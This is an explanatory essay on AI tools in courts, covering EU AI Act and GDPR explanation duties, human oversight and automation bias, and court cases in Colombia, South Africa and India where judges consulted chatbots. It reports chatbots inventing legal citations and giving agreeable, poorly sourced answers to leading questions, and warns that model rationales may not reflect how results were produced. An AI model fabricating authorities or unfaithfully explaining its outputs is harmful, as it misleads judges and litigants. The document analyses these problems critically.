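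*Silicon Formalism* (2026) gave a GPT model a case from an earlier experiment with professional judges. It found no logical errors in the model's legal rationales, no sign of invented material and no preference for the more sympathetic party. This is encouraging if a court wants a sound draft, but good legal reasoning is not evidence that an explanation is faithful, because a sound argument for a result may differ from what produced the result.

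Human judges have the same weakness. In another experiment discussed in *Silicon Formalism*, judges were more likely than students to favour a sympathetic defendant and were less influenced by precedent. Courts still accept a judge's reasons as a justification that an appeal court can test. A model's rationale can serve as a proposed justification if the judge checks it and adopts it as her own, but it should not be treated as an account of how the software works.

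Faithfulness matters for litigants too. The individual reasons in the German letters raised the rating of automated decisions by more than a point, although participants could not check whether those reasons were true. A language model could write an equally specific letter for every refusal, so an authority could gain most of the apparent fairness by giving reasons that had little to do with its decisions.

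### Simple models and long files

One solution is to use a model simple enough to need no separate explanation. Like the PSA, the invented score fits on a card, so anyone can correct an entry and recalculate the score. The formula is the explanation, so the explanation cannot misrepresent how the score was calculated. This is safer than training a simple model to imitate a complex one, a method Chen and colleagues mention. The imitation may be easy to read, but where the two models disagree, it explains a result the complex model did not produce.

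Simple risk scores seem to be nearly as accurate as complex ones, as the study that Justice Abrahamson cited in the Loomis case suggested. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) notes that age and convictions alone come close to the accuracy of COMPAS, which evaluates 137 variables. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older statistical methods, probably because risk tools use only a few recorded facts. They found only one advanced machine-learning tool in use for this purpose, at Pennsylvania's parole board. A court that chooses an opaque risk score should therefore have to show that the score predicts better than a short public formula.

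This argument is weaker for disputes that depend on long documents, because machine learning has its largest advantage with complex data such as text. Before a simple formula can use medical reports, witness statements or a contract, someone must turn them into entries, and that step involves much of the judgment. In the violin teacher's claim, a formula might add 30,000 yuan for a permanent injury. Both sides could understand the formula and still disagree about whether the clerk, or a language model, should have entered "permanent" when two doctors had reached opposite conclusions.

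The Los Angeles assistant is a possible compromise for some of these cases. It divides the law into seven requirements and most of those into smaller questions. A language model answers each question with citations, and a case that fails any part of a requirement fails that requirement. The model's reading remains opaque, but a user can see which answer caused the failure and check the cited page. This works because California law lists what a debt buyer must allege and prove. It would work less well for the violin teacher, because no similar checklist can settle how much she should receive for losing her profession.

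## European Union law on explanation and human oversight

If the violin teacher sued in a court in the European Union, and the court's software suggested damages of €40,000 to €60,000, two European laws would be relevant. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Most of its duties fall on the companies that build risky systems ("providers") and the organisations that use them ("deployers"). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people rights over automated decisions that use their personal data. From December 2027 at the earliest, the AI Act will require the court to tell the teacher about the software, which Chinese rules do not expressly require. Two GDPR judgments on credit scores give more detail on what an explanation must contain, but it is less certain how far they bind judges.

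### Which court tools are high-risk

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Under point 8(a) of Annex III, these include systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a particular case. Systems intended for similar use in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, are also included. Point 8(a) does not cover an insurer that runs the same damages software to prepare an offer, because the insurer is neither a court nor a dispute resolution body.

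The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the list, and the Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives worked examples. The example closest to the damages software is a system that groups similar claims, finds earlier decisions and uses their outcomes to suggest text for the judgment. The Commission classes it as high-risk because its combined output may materially influence the decision. A provider can't avoid this classification by dividing the system into modules that each look harmless.

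Systems that draft judgments are also high-risk, even for small claims. The Shenzhen system would probably count as high-risk in the EU because the model writes the reasons for the judgment, although the judge decides the case first.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome. The system must do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of human work already completed, detect patterns or deviations in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment that someone else will make. A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. The Commission's draft examples sort court tools as follows:

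| Tool | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment or its reasoning | High-risk |
| Selects precedents by analysing the facts of the case | High-risk |
| Searches case law, including in ordinary language, and summarises the results | Exempt |
| Sorts incoming claims by type | Exempt |
| Improves the style of a finished judgment | Exempt |
| Checks a finished draft for facts it does not address | Exempt |
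| Builds a chronology from the evidence | Outside point 8(a) |
| Transcribes hearings or assigns cases by workload | Outside point 8(a) |

Some of these distinctions will be hard to maintain. A judge could type a full description of the teacher's injury into an exempt search engine and get much the same list of precedents as a high-risk system would produce. The chronology is a more serious problem. The Commission assumes that software can reconstruct events without evaluating the evidence, but if two documents date a payment differently, the software has to choose one date or show both. A chronology that leaves out an event can influence a judge as much as a suggested award, but the software's provider would owe the judge none of the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

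The exemption for detecting deviations is relevant to warnings like those in Chinese courts, but it applies only if the system is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. An audit of last year's awards would qualify. A warning that reaches the judge before she issues her judgment probably would not, because it is meant to make her reconsider, although a provider could argue that her second look is the proper review.

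Providers classify their own systems. A provider that claims an exemption must document its assessment and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments to the Act removed the short summary of the provider's grounds from the database entry, so outsiders will be able to see which exemption the provider claims but not its reasons.

The guidelines are not binding, and the examples are still in draft. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from a compliance company, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. No court appears to have ruled on point 8(a) yet.

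### Arbitration and mediation

Recital 61, in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, treats tools for alternative dispute resolution bodies as high-risk when the outcome of the proceedings has legal effects for the parties. *Clashing Frameworks* (2025), an article on the Act and arbitration, describes the same condition. An arbitrator's award binds the parties, so the condition covers software that helps an arbitrator find facts or apply the law.

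Mediation software is harder to classify than court software. A mediator imposes nothing, but a settlement the parties sign is a contract, which has legal effects in the ordinary sense. A provider could argue that these effects come from the parties' consent and not from the proceedings. To fall under point 8(a) of Annex III to the AI Act, the software must also do something similar to legal research or applying the law. A tool that estimates what a court would award a party arguably does this, while one that proposes the midpoint between two confidential offers does not. The Commission's worked examples for point 8(a) all concern courts, so they give mediators little guidance.

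### When the duties apply

The duties for high-risk court tools were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The preamble attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national enforcement (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026).

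The law presumes that a provider who follows the standards complies with the corresponding duties. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

The Act will apply to tools already in use by December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that, but tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Courts seem likely to count as public authorities here. If they do, a ministry that installs the damages software in November 2027 could run it unchanged for 32 months after the new rules begin. A private arbitration body with the same software would have no final deadline.

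The right to an explanation in Article 86 has arguably applied since August 2026, because the amendments did not postpone the chapter that contains it. In practice, it probably does not help litigants yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define that class do not apply until December 2027. The transitional rule for older tools also exempts their operators from nearly the whole Act, not just the postponed chapter.

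Courts that use AI must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, although since July 2026 the Act has stated that they need not guarantee any particular level of it.

### What the provider owes the court

Article 13, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy and limits, and foreseeable circumstances that could make it less accurate. For the damages software, the instructions might state that the midpoint of its range differs from the eventual award by 12% on average, but by 30% for self-employed claimants. These figures are more specific than Wisconsin's general cautions about COMPAS, and a judge could use them to estimate roughly how much to distrust a range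 for a self-employed violin teacher.

This is a system-level explanation. The provider must report performance for particular groups only "when appropriate", and describe the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable". If the software cannot show which past cases produced the €40,000, Article 13 does not clearly require the provider to add that function. The court could argue, however, that nobody can interpret a range without knowing what it is based on. The article does not require anyone to give the instructions to the teacher.

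Article 14 of the Commission's text requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice malfunctions and interpret the output correctly. The overseer must also be able to stop the system, decline to use it in any particular situation, and disregard, override or reverse its output.

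Software that blocked an award of €90,000 because it lay outside the range would fail this test. Software that held the judgment until the court president approved the departure would probably fail too, because the judge could not override it on her own. Software that only logged the departure would probably pass. The law firm DLA Piper advises organisations to record and analyse overrides and to use patterns of disagreement to improve the system. That is good advice for a company checking its own staff, but a court that followed it would need to limit who can see which judge disagreed.

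Article 14 also requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly with systems that give people recommendations. It does not mention anchoring, which can affect even a judge who checks the range carefully and rejects it. Nor does it require the system to hide the range until the judge has recorded her own figure, though doing so would serve the article's purpose.

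### What the court owes the parties

Article 26 sets out the court's duties as deployer. The court must follow the system's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If the clerk's form has no field for the claimant's occupation, the software treats the teacher like an office worker, and she could argue that the court has breached this duty. The court must also monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. An appeal could easily take longer, so a court would be wise to keep the logs until the case is over.

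The court must then inform natural persons that they are subject to the use of the system. The teacher and the delivery rider would receive this notice, but the rider's insurer would not if it were a party, because it is a company. Under Recital 93, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the notice should also cover the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and the right to an explanation. Recitals guide interpretation but do not create duties of their own.

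In the Commission's text of the AI Act, Article 86 gives a right to explanation to anyone subject to a decision that a deployer takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, in a way that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

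If the judge awarded the teacher €60,000, the court might explain that the software had suggested €40,000 to €60,000, that the judge took this as her starting point, and that she chose the top of the range because the teacher could no longer play. Ordinary judicial reasons might not mention the software's range, and knowing about it would let the teacher argue on appeal that the judge should not have started from it. But Article 86 does not expressly entitle her to the list of matched cases, the clerk's entries or an account of how the software calculated the range. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, contends that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A court that accepted this view would probably have to disclose at least the clerk's entries.

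The rider has a weaker claim to an explanation if the judge overrides the software's range and orders him to pay €90,000. He would want to know why she rejected a lower figure, but she could answer that she did not base her decision on the output. He would have to rely on her judicial reasons, which need not mention the software unless national law requires it.

### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

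Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and the GDPR provides a related one. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A person subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15. These rights would offer little protection if an organisation could avoid them by having an employee sign off the computer's result.

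The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed a similar problem in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA what data the score was based on. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions, because the bank decided whether to lend.

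The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, nobody could give the woman a proper explanation. The bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell her.

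The same test could apply to the damages software if judges adopted its ranges almost automatically. The suggested range would then count as the decision under Article 22, even if a judge signed it. The court could use the software lawfully only under one of the article's exceptions, most plausibly a national law that authorised the practice and protected the parties.

Proving that judges draw strongly on the software would be difficult. Frequent agreement between judges and the software is not enough, as the Dane County bail trial showed, so a claimant would need to compare awards made with and without the range. The SCHUFA judgment also concerned a private agency and a contract, so a court could argue that a judge, who hears evidence and must give reasons, is in a different position from a bank clerk. That argument is strong if the judge really weighs the evidence, but approving 15 ranges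 in an afternoon would weaken it.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what an explanation contains

In February 2025 the Court of Justice decided what "meaningful information" requires. The case concerned a customer who spent years trying to find out why a mobile phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

The Court of Justice held that the person is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data to reach the result, which in effect requires the explanation to be faithful. It must also be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

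For the damages software, such an explanation might read: "The software recorded your occupation as office work. If it had recorded professional musician, the range would have been €65,000 to €95,000." This would reveal the wrong entry but not a poor choice of matching cases. The judgment links the explanation to the person's right to contest the decision, so the teacher could argue that she also needs the list of cases.

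The company had relied on trade secrecy. Austrian law generally excluded access to information that would endanger a trade secret, and the Court of Justice ruled that EU law does not allow a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Eric Loomis had no such procedure in Wisconsin. A judge following the EU procedure might keep the damages software's code confidential but disclose how the teacher's occupation affected her range.

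### How far the rulings reach judges

The GDPR applies to courts, but data-protection authorities cannot supervise what courts do in their judicial capacity, because that could threaten judicial independence. In *X and Z v Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2022), the Court of Justice read "judicial capacity" broadly enough to include a court's decision to let journalists see case documents. Consulting software about an award is more central to judging than that decision, so it is almost certainly included too.

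The teacher therefore could not take her complaint to the authority that helped the Austrian phone customer. She would have to raise it on appeal, bring a separate court claim where national law allows one, or complain to a supervisory body within the judiciary if her country has one. National law may also restrict her rights of access where necessary and proportionate to protect judicial independence and proceedings.

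Criminal cases usually fall under a separate directive on police and criminal justice data, not the GDPR. That directive has its own restriction on solely automated decisions. The man in the theft case could cite both credit judgments by analogy, but neither decided what a defendant may learn about a suggested sentence.

Supervision under the AI Act has a similar limit. The EU's AI Office will supervise many systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, but national authorities will supervise those used in the administration of justice. The Act forbids these authorities to interfere with courts acting in their judicial capacity. They could order a provider to correct the instructions for the damages software, but could not tell the judge that she had given its range too much weight.

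The two laws leave a gap when a judge relies on a tool only moderately. If the range effectively decides the case, the GDPR rulings support an explanation of how the software produced it. If the judge treats the range as one consideration among several, the teacher has only Article 86, which covers the software's role and the main elements of the decision. An article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, predicts that Article 86 may have limited practical impact because the GDPR right overshadows it and it applies only to high-risk systems. This may be too pessimistic for court recommendations, since most leave the judge a real choice and so fall outside the GDPR right.

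### Whether people can do the overseeing

The American scholar Ben Green has a more basic objection to rules like Article 14. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. People accept bad advice and reject good advice, and explanations do not reliably help them tell the two apart. Green argues that oversight rules therefore do harm, because they give officials a reason to adopt flawed or controversial tools and shift the blame for errors onto the person overseeing the tool.

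Suppose, for example, that the software's range is badly wrong in 10 of every 100 cases. Judges notice the error in four of those 10, but wrongly reject the range in six of the other 90. The court then makes 12 bad awards instead of 10, and can still tell the public that a judge checked every one. The bail study in which 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm suggests that such numbers are possible, at least for forecasts.

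Defenders of the AI Act can reply that Article 14 regulates the system's design as well as its user. The provider must build in the means of oversight, and separate articles require it to manage risks, use suitable data and achieve appropriate accuracy. Article 14 describes oversight as especially relevant to risks that persist despite these requirements. A provider could not lawfully sell inaccurate software for assessing damages and rely on judges to catch its mistakes.

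This answers Green's claim about legitimacy better than his claim about ability. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) find in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. The provider of the damages software can put a warning on the screen, but it cannot reduce a judge's caseload or stop her superiors from rewarding speed. The court can do both, yet the Act gives the provider the duty to make overseers aware of the bias. Awareness is also hard to enforce, because a judge who knows about automation bias can still accept a bad range when she is tired.

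Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the tool. The Act requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and to describe in that assessment how they will carry out human oversight, but they do not have to show that the oversight catches errors. The missing technical standards could partly fill this gap, since Article 14 calls for systems that people can "effectively" oversee. A standard could require providers to plant errors in some of the damages software's ranges, test the software with judges, and report how many errors the judges caught and how many sound ranges they rejected.

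## Judges who consulted chatbots and the rules that followed

A judge can get a recommendation from a public chatbot without telling the parties or the court's administrators. The EU's AI Act regulates systems intended for judicial work, so most of the duties it sets for court tools probably don't apply to a general-purpose chatbot. Higher courts in Colombia and South Africa have each examined a judgment for signs that a chatbot had done the judge's work. The Colombian judge had included his questions and the chatbot's answers in the judgment, and the South African judgment cited a case that did not exist.

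### Four questions about a child's therapy

In January 2023, a Colombian circuit judge decided an appeal about an autistic boy's medical costs. The boy's mother, identified as Blanca in the published ruling, was a single parent living in extreme poverty. She had asked his health insurer to waive his therapy fees and pay for transport to the sessions, and then brought a *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights. A municipal judge ruled for her on both points, and the insurer appealed.

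The circuit judge upheld that ruling. He then announced that he would use AI to "extend the arguments" for his decision, and included in the judgment four questions he had put to ChatGPT 3.5. He asked whether an autistic minor is exempt from therapy fees, whether courts should grant a *tutela* in such cases, whether charging the fee is a barrier to health care, and whether the Constitutional Court had ruled favourably in similar cases.

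ChatGPT answered yes to the first, third and fourth questions. On the second, it said that a court would probably grant the *tutela* if the fee was harming the child's right to health, but that every case was different. The questions invited agreement, so the responses gave the judge little reason to reconsider. The answers were also weak legal research. The first cited a 2015 law, but the Constitutional Court later based the exemption on two other laws and a decree. The fourth mentioned favourable rulings but did not name one that a reader could look up.

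The Constitutional Court initially did not select the case for review, but took it after two of its justices and the national ombudsman pressed it to. In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), the court asked whether a judge or an AI had made the decision, and whether the reasons were proper or the product of bias and hallucinations (plausible statements that a chatbot has made up). It took evidence from the judge, consulted universities and OpenAI, and asked ChatGPT the judge's questions again. Repeating the questions could help the court assess the answers, but could not show whether the judge had made up his mind before asking them.

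### Assistance or replacement

The Constitutional Court held that ChatGPT had not replaced the judge, essentially because he had reasoned and decided the case before he used it. The court found from the order of his judgment that he turned to ChatGPT only after stating his position, setting out the constitutional rules, identifying a precedent with matching facts, and concluding that the fees were a barrier to the boy's care. The judge also testified that he had already made the decision himself. The court therefore found no breach of due process and left the decision valid.

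This test depends on sequence, like Shenzhen's rule that the judge decides first. The Colombian judgment passes a rough version of it, because a complete argument remains when the four questions and answers are deleted. But a judge who consulted ChatGPT first could have written the same document, since the order of paragraphs in a judgment need not match the order in which the judge worked. The Constitutional Court had only the text and the judge's word as evidence of that order, whereas Shenzhen's software logs the judge's decision points.

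There is little reason to doubt this judge. He volunteered the whole exchange, and the municipal judge had already reached the same result without a chatbot. The Constitutional Court corrected one part of the outcome by extending the transport order to cover specialist appointments as well as therapy. The chatbot did not cause that omission, because none of the four questions had been about transport.

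The court nevertheless found that the judge had not fully met the principles of transparency and responsibility. He had respected privacy, because he gave ChatGPT no personal details about the boy or the parties. The court listed 12 principles for judicial staff, including verification, human control and a ban on substituting AI for human reasoning. It also ordered the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, which runs Colombia's judiciary, to publish guidance within four months. The Consejo sent the ruling to judicial staff throughout the country in September 2024 with its *Circular PCSJC24-37* (2024).

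The judge's disclosure that he had used a chatbot led to a review that ended 18 months after his decision. A colleague who asked a chatbot the same questions without disclosing it would probably have attracted no attention. A transparency principle that nobody can enforce against judges who don't disclose their use may therefore discourage disclosure.

### A fictitious case in Johannesburg

In the South African dispute over school fees, a wealthy divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. In December 2025, an acting judge (a practising lawyer sitting temporarily as a judge) ordered that the children stay at the private school. The father sought permission to appeal, which suspended the order. In March 2026, the acting judge refused permission and, at the mother's request, put the order into effect while the father took his case to a higher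 court. The father then urgently appealed against that enforcement.

Three judges of the High Court of South Africa in Johannesburg heard the urgent appeal in May and gave judgment on 31 July 2026. Shortly before the hearing, the father's lawyers had filed a note listing 11 errors in the acting judge's March judgment. The appeal judgment, *FJL v TGO* (2026), lists 12 in a table. The acting judge had given some real cases the citations of unrelated ones, and some quotations came from a different case or combined passages from two. The acting judge had also cited a case that did not exist, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", in five paragraphs.

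The senior librarian of the Johannesburg advocates' society and a court researcher confirmed the list. The March judgment attributed some of the incorrect references to the mother's junior counsel, but both sides agreed that she had not supplied them. The errors therefore seem to have entered the judgment after the lawyers had finished their work. Errors at that stage are a problem because the parties cannot respond to a judge's own research before it becomes part of the decision.

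The division already warns acting judges in its induction programme not to rely on AI for citations or case summaries. It refers them to the English guidance because South Africa does not yet have its own.

### What the three judges decided

In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (2026), the South African lawyer Dario Milo calls *FJL v TGO* the common law world's leading judicial discussion of the risk that judges will delegate decisions to AI. That description fits only one of the case's two opinions. Judge Wright, writing for himself and Judge Mahosi, did "not find it necessary to enter the lists about AI"; he found the enforcement order correct on the facts and dismissed the appeal.

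Judge Ingrid Opperman agreed with the result but wrote separately about the errors. She thought AI was the most plausible explanation, at least for the fictitious case, but made no finding that the acting judge had used it. She had not asked him, because a private conversation between judges would have excluded the parties. He would have to give his explanation to the Legal Practice Council, which disciplines lawyers, and she said she would send her judgment to the Council.

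Opperman distinguished AI as an assistant from AI as a decision-maker or "verifier of last instance". On her reading of practice in Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States, judges may use AI for summaries, research, editing and drafting support if they check the output and remain responsible for the judgment. They may not delegate the reasoning or the result. If she had been able to conclude that a machine was the true decision-maker, she would have found a breach of section 34 of the South African constitution, which guarantees a fair public hearing before a court.

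This statement does not bind later courts, because the result did not depend on it. The judgment also does not require judges to disclose their use of AI. The court said that a judgment must not come from a process that hides how the judge reached the conclusion, but it did not specify what a judge must reveal.

The distinction is also hard to apply to the case itself, because the published text does not show which way the acting judge used the chatbot. The fictitious citation could have come from a chatbot that decided everything, or from one that he asked for supporting authorities after he had made up his mind. The second would resemble the Colombian case, though with far worse checking.

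Fabricated citations will also become a poorer clue that judges are delegating their reasoning as chatbots improve. Suppose chatbots supply the real reasoning in 100 judgments, 20 of these cite a fictitious case, and lawyers notice half of the fictitious cases, so ten judgments come under suspicion. If a better model invents a case in only two of the 100, lawyers will notice one, even though judges are delegating just as much as before.

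### What happens to the parties

Courts must decide how a flawed judgment affects people who did nothing wrong. In *FJL v TGO*, both sides accepted that the errors did not void the March judgment. The majority asked whether the order was right. Opperman thought the father was entitled to a decision based on real law, so she reconsidered enforcement from the beginning. She reached the same result because he had caused the crisis by stopping the fees, and because a move during the school year would harm the children.

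India's Supreme Court took a much stricter view on 2 July 2026 in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank*, which Opperman quotes. A company law tribunal in Mumbai had relied on fake precedents, and an appeal tribunal had confirmed its orders. The Supreme Court set the orders aside and sent the case back. It held that a decision resting on such material "is no decision in the eyes of the law", even if the material made no difference to the outcome. Opperman does not say how the fake precedents were discovered, or whether the tribunal had claimed to check them. The orders had survived one appeal, so an appeal is not a reliable way to catch fake precedents.

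The Indian rule is easy to apply because the appeal court doesn't have to work out how much the fake precedent influenced the judge. It also gives judges a strong reason to check their citations. But it can punish a litigant for what the judge did. Under that rule, the Johannesburg court would have had to set aside the enforcement order, and the mother would have had to begin again while her children's schooling was in doubt. Opperman's approach gave the father a proper application of the law without that delay, and left the acting judge's conduct to a disciplinary body. That approach works best when the appeal judges can decide the matter from the papers. If the outcome depended on which witness to believe, they would probably need a new hearing.

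Neither approach deals with a judge who delegates a decision to software that cites only real cases. The Indian ruling expressly excludes the "rightful use of AI" from its scope.

### The English position statement

The English judiciary regulates judges' use of AI mainly by controlling which tools they use. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published on 9 October 2026, commits the judiciary to adopting AI to "support but not replace" judicial decision-making. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued it. In 2023 he said publicly that he had used ChatGPT to summarise an area of law for a judgment, and called it "jolly useful".

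According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, the statement prohibits AI from deciding a case or replacing the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve any AI-generated material. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the United Kingdom and have web access disabled. A steering group reviews each new tool or use before it goes ahead. The judiciary has started with lower-risk tasks such as transcription, summaries and chronologies, and is also using pilots to examine how much human checking the outputs need.

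These controls should reduce leaks of confidential information and keep judges away from unsuitable products. They do less to show whether a judge has thought for herself, since even an approved summary can shape her decision.

The statement complements the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025). *The right to a human judge*, by the law firm Webber Wentzel, notes that under this guidance judges are "not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work" behind a judgment, including work done with AI. The new statement does not appear to change this, or to require judges to keep the prompts they type or the tool's outputs.

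Witnesses may soon face a stricter rule than judges. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, has recommended that people declare to the court when they used AI to prepare witness statements and expert reports. A witness statement is supposed to be the witness's own recollection, so the other side needs to know if software wrote it. Similar reasoning could apply to judges, since a judgment is supposed to be the judge's own work.

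### India's draft regulations

The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) are much more detailed, but the court published them as a draft on 3 June and later extended the deadline for comments to 15 July. There is no clear evidence that it has adopted them since. If it does, the Supreme Court and each High Court would set their own starting dates, which could differ between provisions.

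The draft prohibits judges from reaching any outcome by algorithm alone or "solely" on the basis of AI-generated material. A judge who skimmed and signed a ruling drafted by a machine could argue that she had not relied on it solely. A separate, stricter clause requires judges to independently evaluate any AI output on adjudication or sentencing. This seems to allow software to suggest 14 months in the theft case as long as the judge really assesses the suggestion. But another provision bars tools that predict the outcome of disputes, and a tool that gives a range based on past sentences might fall under that ban.

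The bans on other tools are clearer. Courts could not use AI to score the risk that someone will reoffend or miss a hearing, so an AI version of the American bail and sentencing scores would be illegal. The draft also forbids continuous AI monitoring of judges, unless another law authorises it. This would probably rule out software that tracks every time a judge departs from a recommendation, as China's Faxin platform reportedly does.

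Users must take reasonable care to verify AI output before relying on it. The officer responsible may waive this check only by recording reasons in writing, while the officer who supervises a tool may reject its output without recording any. This reverses the usual incentive, because accepting an unchecked recommendation creates more paperwork than rejecting one. The waiver also creates a loophole, since an officer could record "lack of time" as the reason in every case.

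### What each set of rules lets a party find out

The two sets of rules differ most on whether parties learn about the AI.

| Question | England and Wales | India (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Are parties told? | No general duty | Yes, when a tool materially assists in ways that may affect their proceedings |
| Are prompts and outputs kept? | No apparent duty | No express rule; courts keep a register of tools, audits and incidents |
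| Who checks the tools? | A central steering group | Court committees, with audits at least once a year |
| How can a party test whether the judge decided? | The judge's reasons and an appeal | The same, plus a complaint to the court about a prohibited use |

The Indian draft also requires courts to declare their use of AI on a standard form. In the theft case, the man would probably learn that software had searched for precedents. The regulations themselves do not entitle him to see the list of cases or the 14-month figure. They let the court demand details when a party used AI in a submission, including which system the party used and how it checked the output, but they do not let parties demand the same from the court.

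A party who suspects that a machine decided the case could complain under the Indian draft, but only to the court that used the system. He would have little evidence without the prompts and outputs. The register could show that the court had approved a research tool and the date of its last audit, but not what the judge typed when deciding his case. It would also have no record of a public chatbot she used on her own phone.

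In both countries, then, a party must rely mostly on the judge's reasons to tell whether she decided the case herself, but a language model can also write convincing reasons.

### The case against telling the parties

There are serious objections to making judges disclose their use of AI. Deliberation is private so that judges can explore ideas they may later reject. A judge in the school case might ask a chatbot for the best argument in the father's favour, find it weak, and rule against him. If the father saw the prompt, he could present it on appeal as proof that the judge had doubts. Judges who expected this would stop testing their views, or would test them only on colleagues, because those conversations stay private.

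New Zealand's guidance, quoted by Webber Wentzel, states that judges need not disclose their use of a chatbot. Judges also do not disclose what their clerks and researchers contribute. A clerk may write a memo recommending a result, and the parties never see it. South African law presumes that judges honour their oath unless there is strong evidence otherwise, and treats their published reasons as the way they account for their decisions. On this view, good reasons are enough whatever helped to produce them, and an appeal can correct bad ones.

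The firm replies that a chatbot's fabrications look like real law, so a judge is less able than usual to notice mistakes in the material she receives. A clerk can also make mistakes, but the judge can ask a clerk where a case came from and expect a truthful answer, while a chatbot may support one fabrication with another.

The argument from good reasons has a further problem, because a fair hearing requires more than a defensible result. South Africa's Constitutional Court held in *Vodacom v Makate* that proper consideration of a case is part of the right to a fair hearing. That case concerned a court's failure to consider material, not the use of AI. But if parties have a right to a judge's consideration, good reasons written by a machine cannot satisfy it, and the parties have an interest in knowing who considered their case. *FJL v TGO* shows how hard this is to prove without disclosure.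 Both sides accepted the list of errors, but Opperman still could not establish whether anyone had used AI.

Some rule-makers now favour disclosure. Council of Europe guidelines from December 2025 say that parties have a right to know which parts of a decision generative AI assisted with. South Africa's unpublished draft policy would require judges to disclose any material contribution by generative AI to a court document, naming the tool and what it contributed, according to press reports cited by the law firm Webber Wentzel. The firm found no binding rule anywhere that requires judges to disclose using AI to produce a judgment. The EU's duty to notify people about high-risk AI systems in courts will not apply before December 2027.

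### Disclosing use without opening the deliberations

Privacy objections apply much more strongly to disclosing a judge's prompts than to disclosing that she used AI. A judge could state which tool she used, for what task, and whether she had already decided. In the violin teacher's case, she might write: "I fixed the award at €90,000 after reading both medical reports. I then used the court's drafting tool for the summary of the evidence." This would not reveal the arguments she considered and rejected. The teacher's opponent would know to check the summary carefully, and an appeal court would know to look for signs that the judge had not read the reports.

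The prompts and outputs could stay sealed unless there was a specific reason to open them, such as a citation to a case that does not exist. An appeal court or disciplinary body would then examine them privately and release only what the parties needed. Court administrators should not have routine access to them. In the Johannesburg case, such a record could have shown whether the fictitious case came from a chatbot, and whether the acting judge had asked for authorities or for a decision. It could also have cleared him if there was another explanation.

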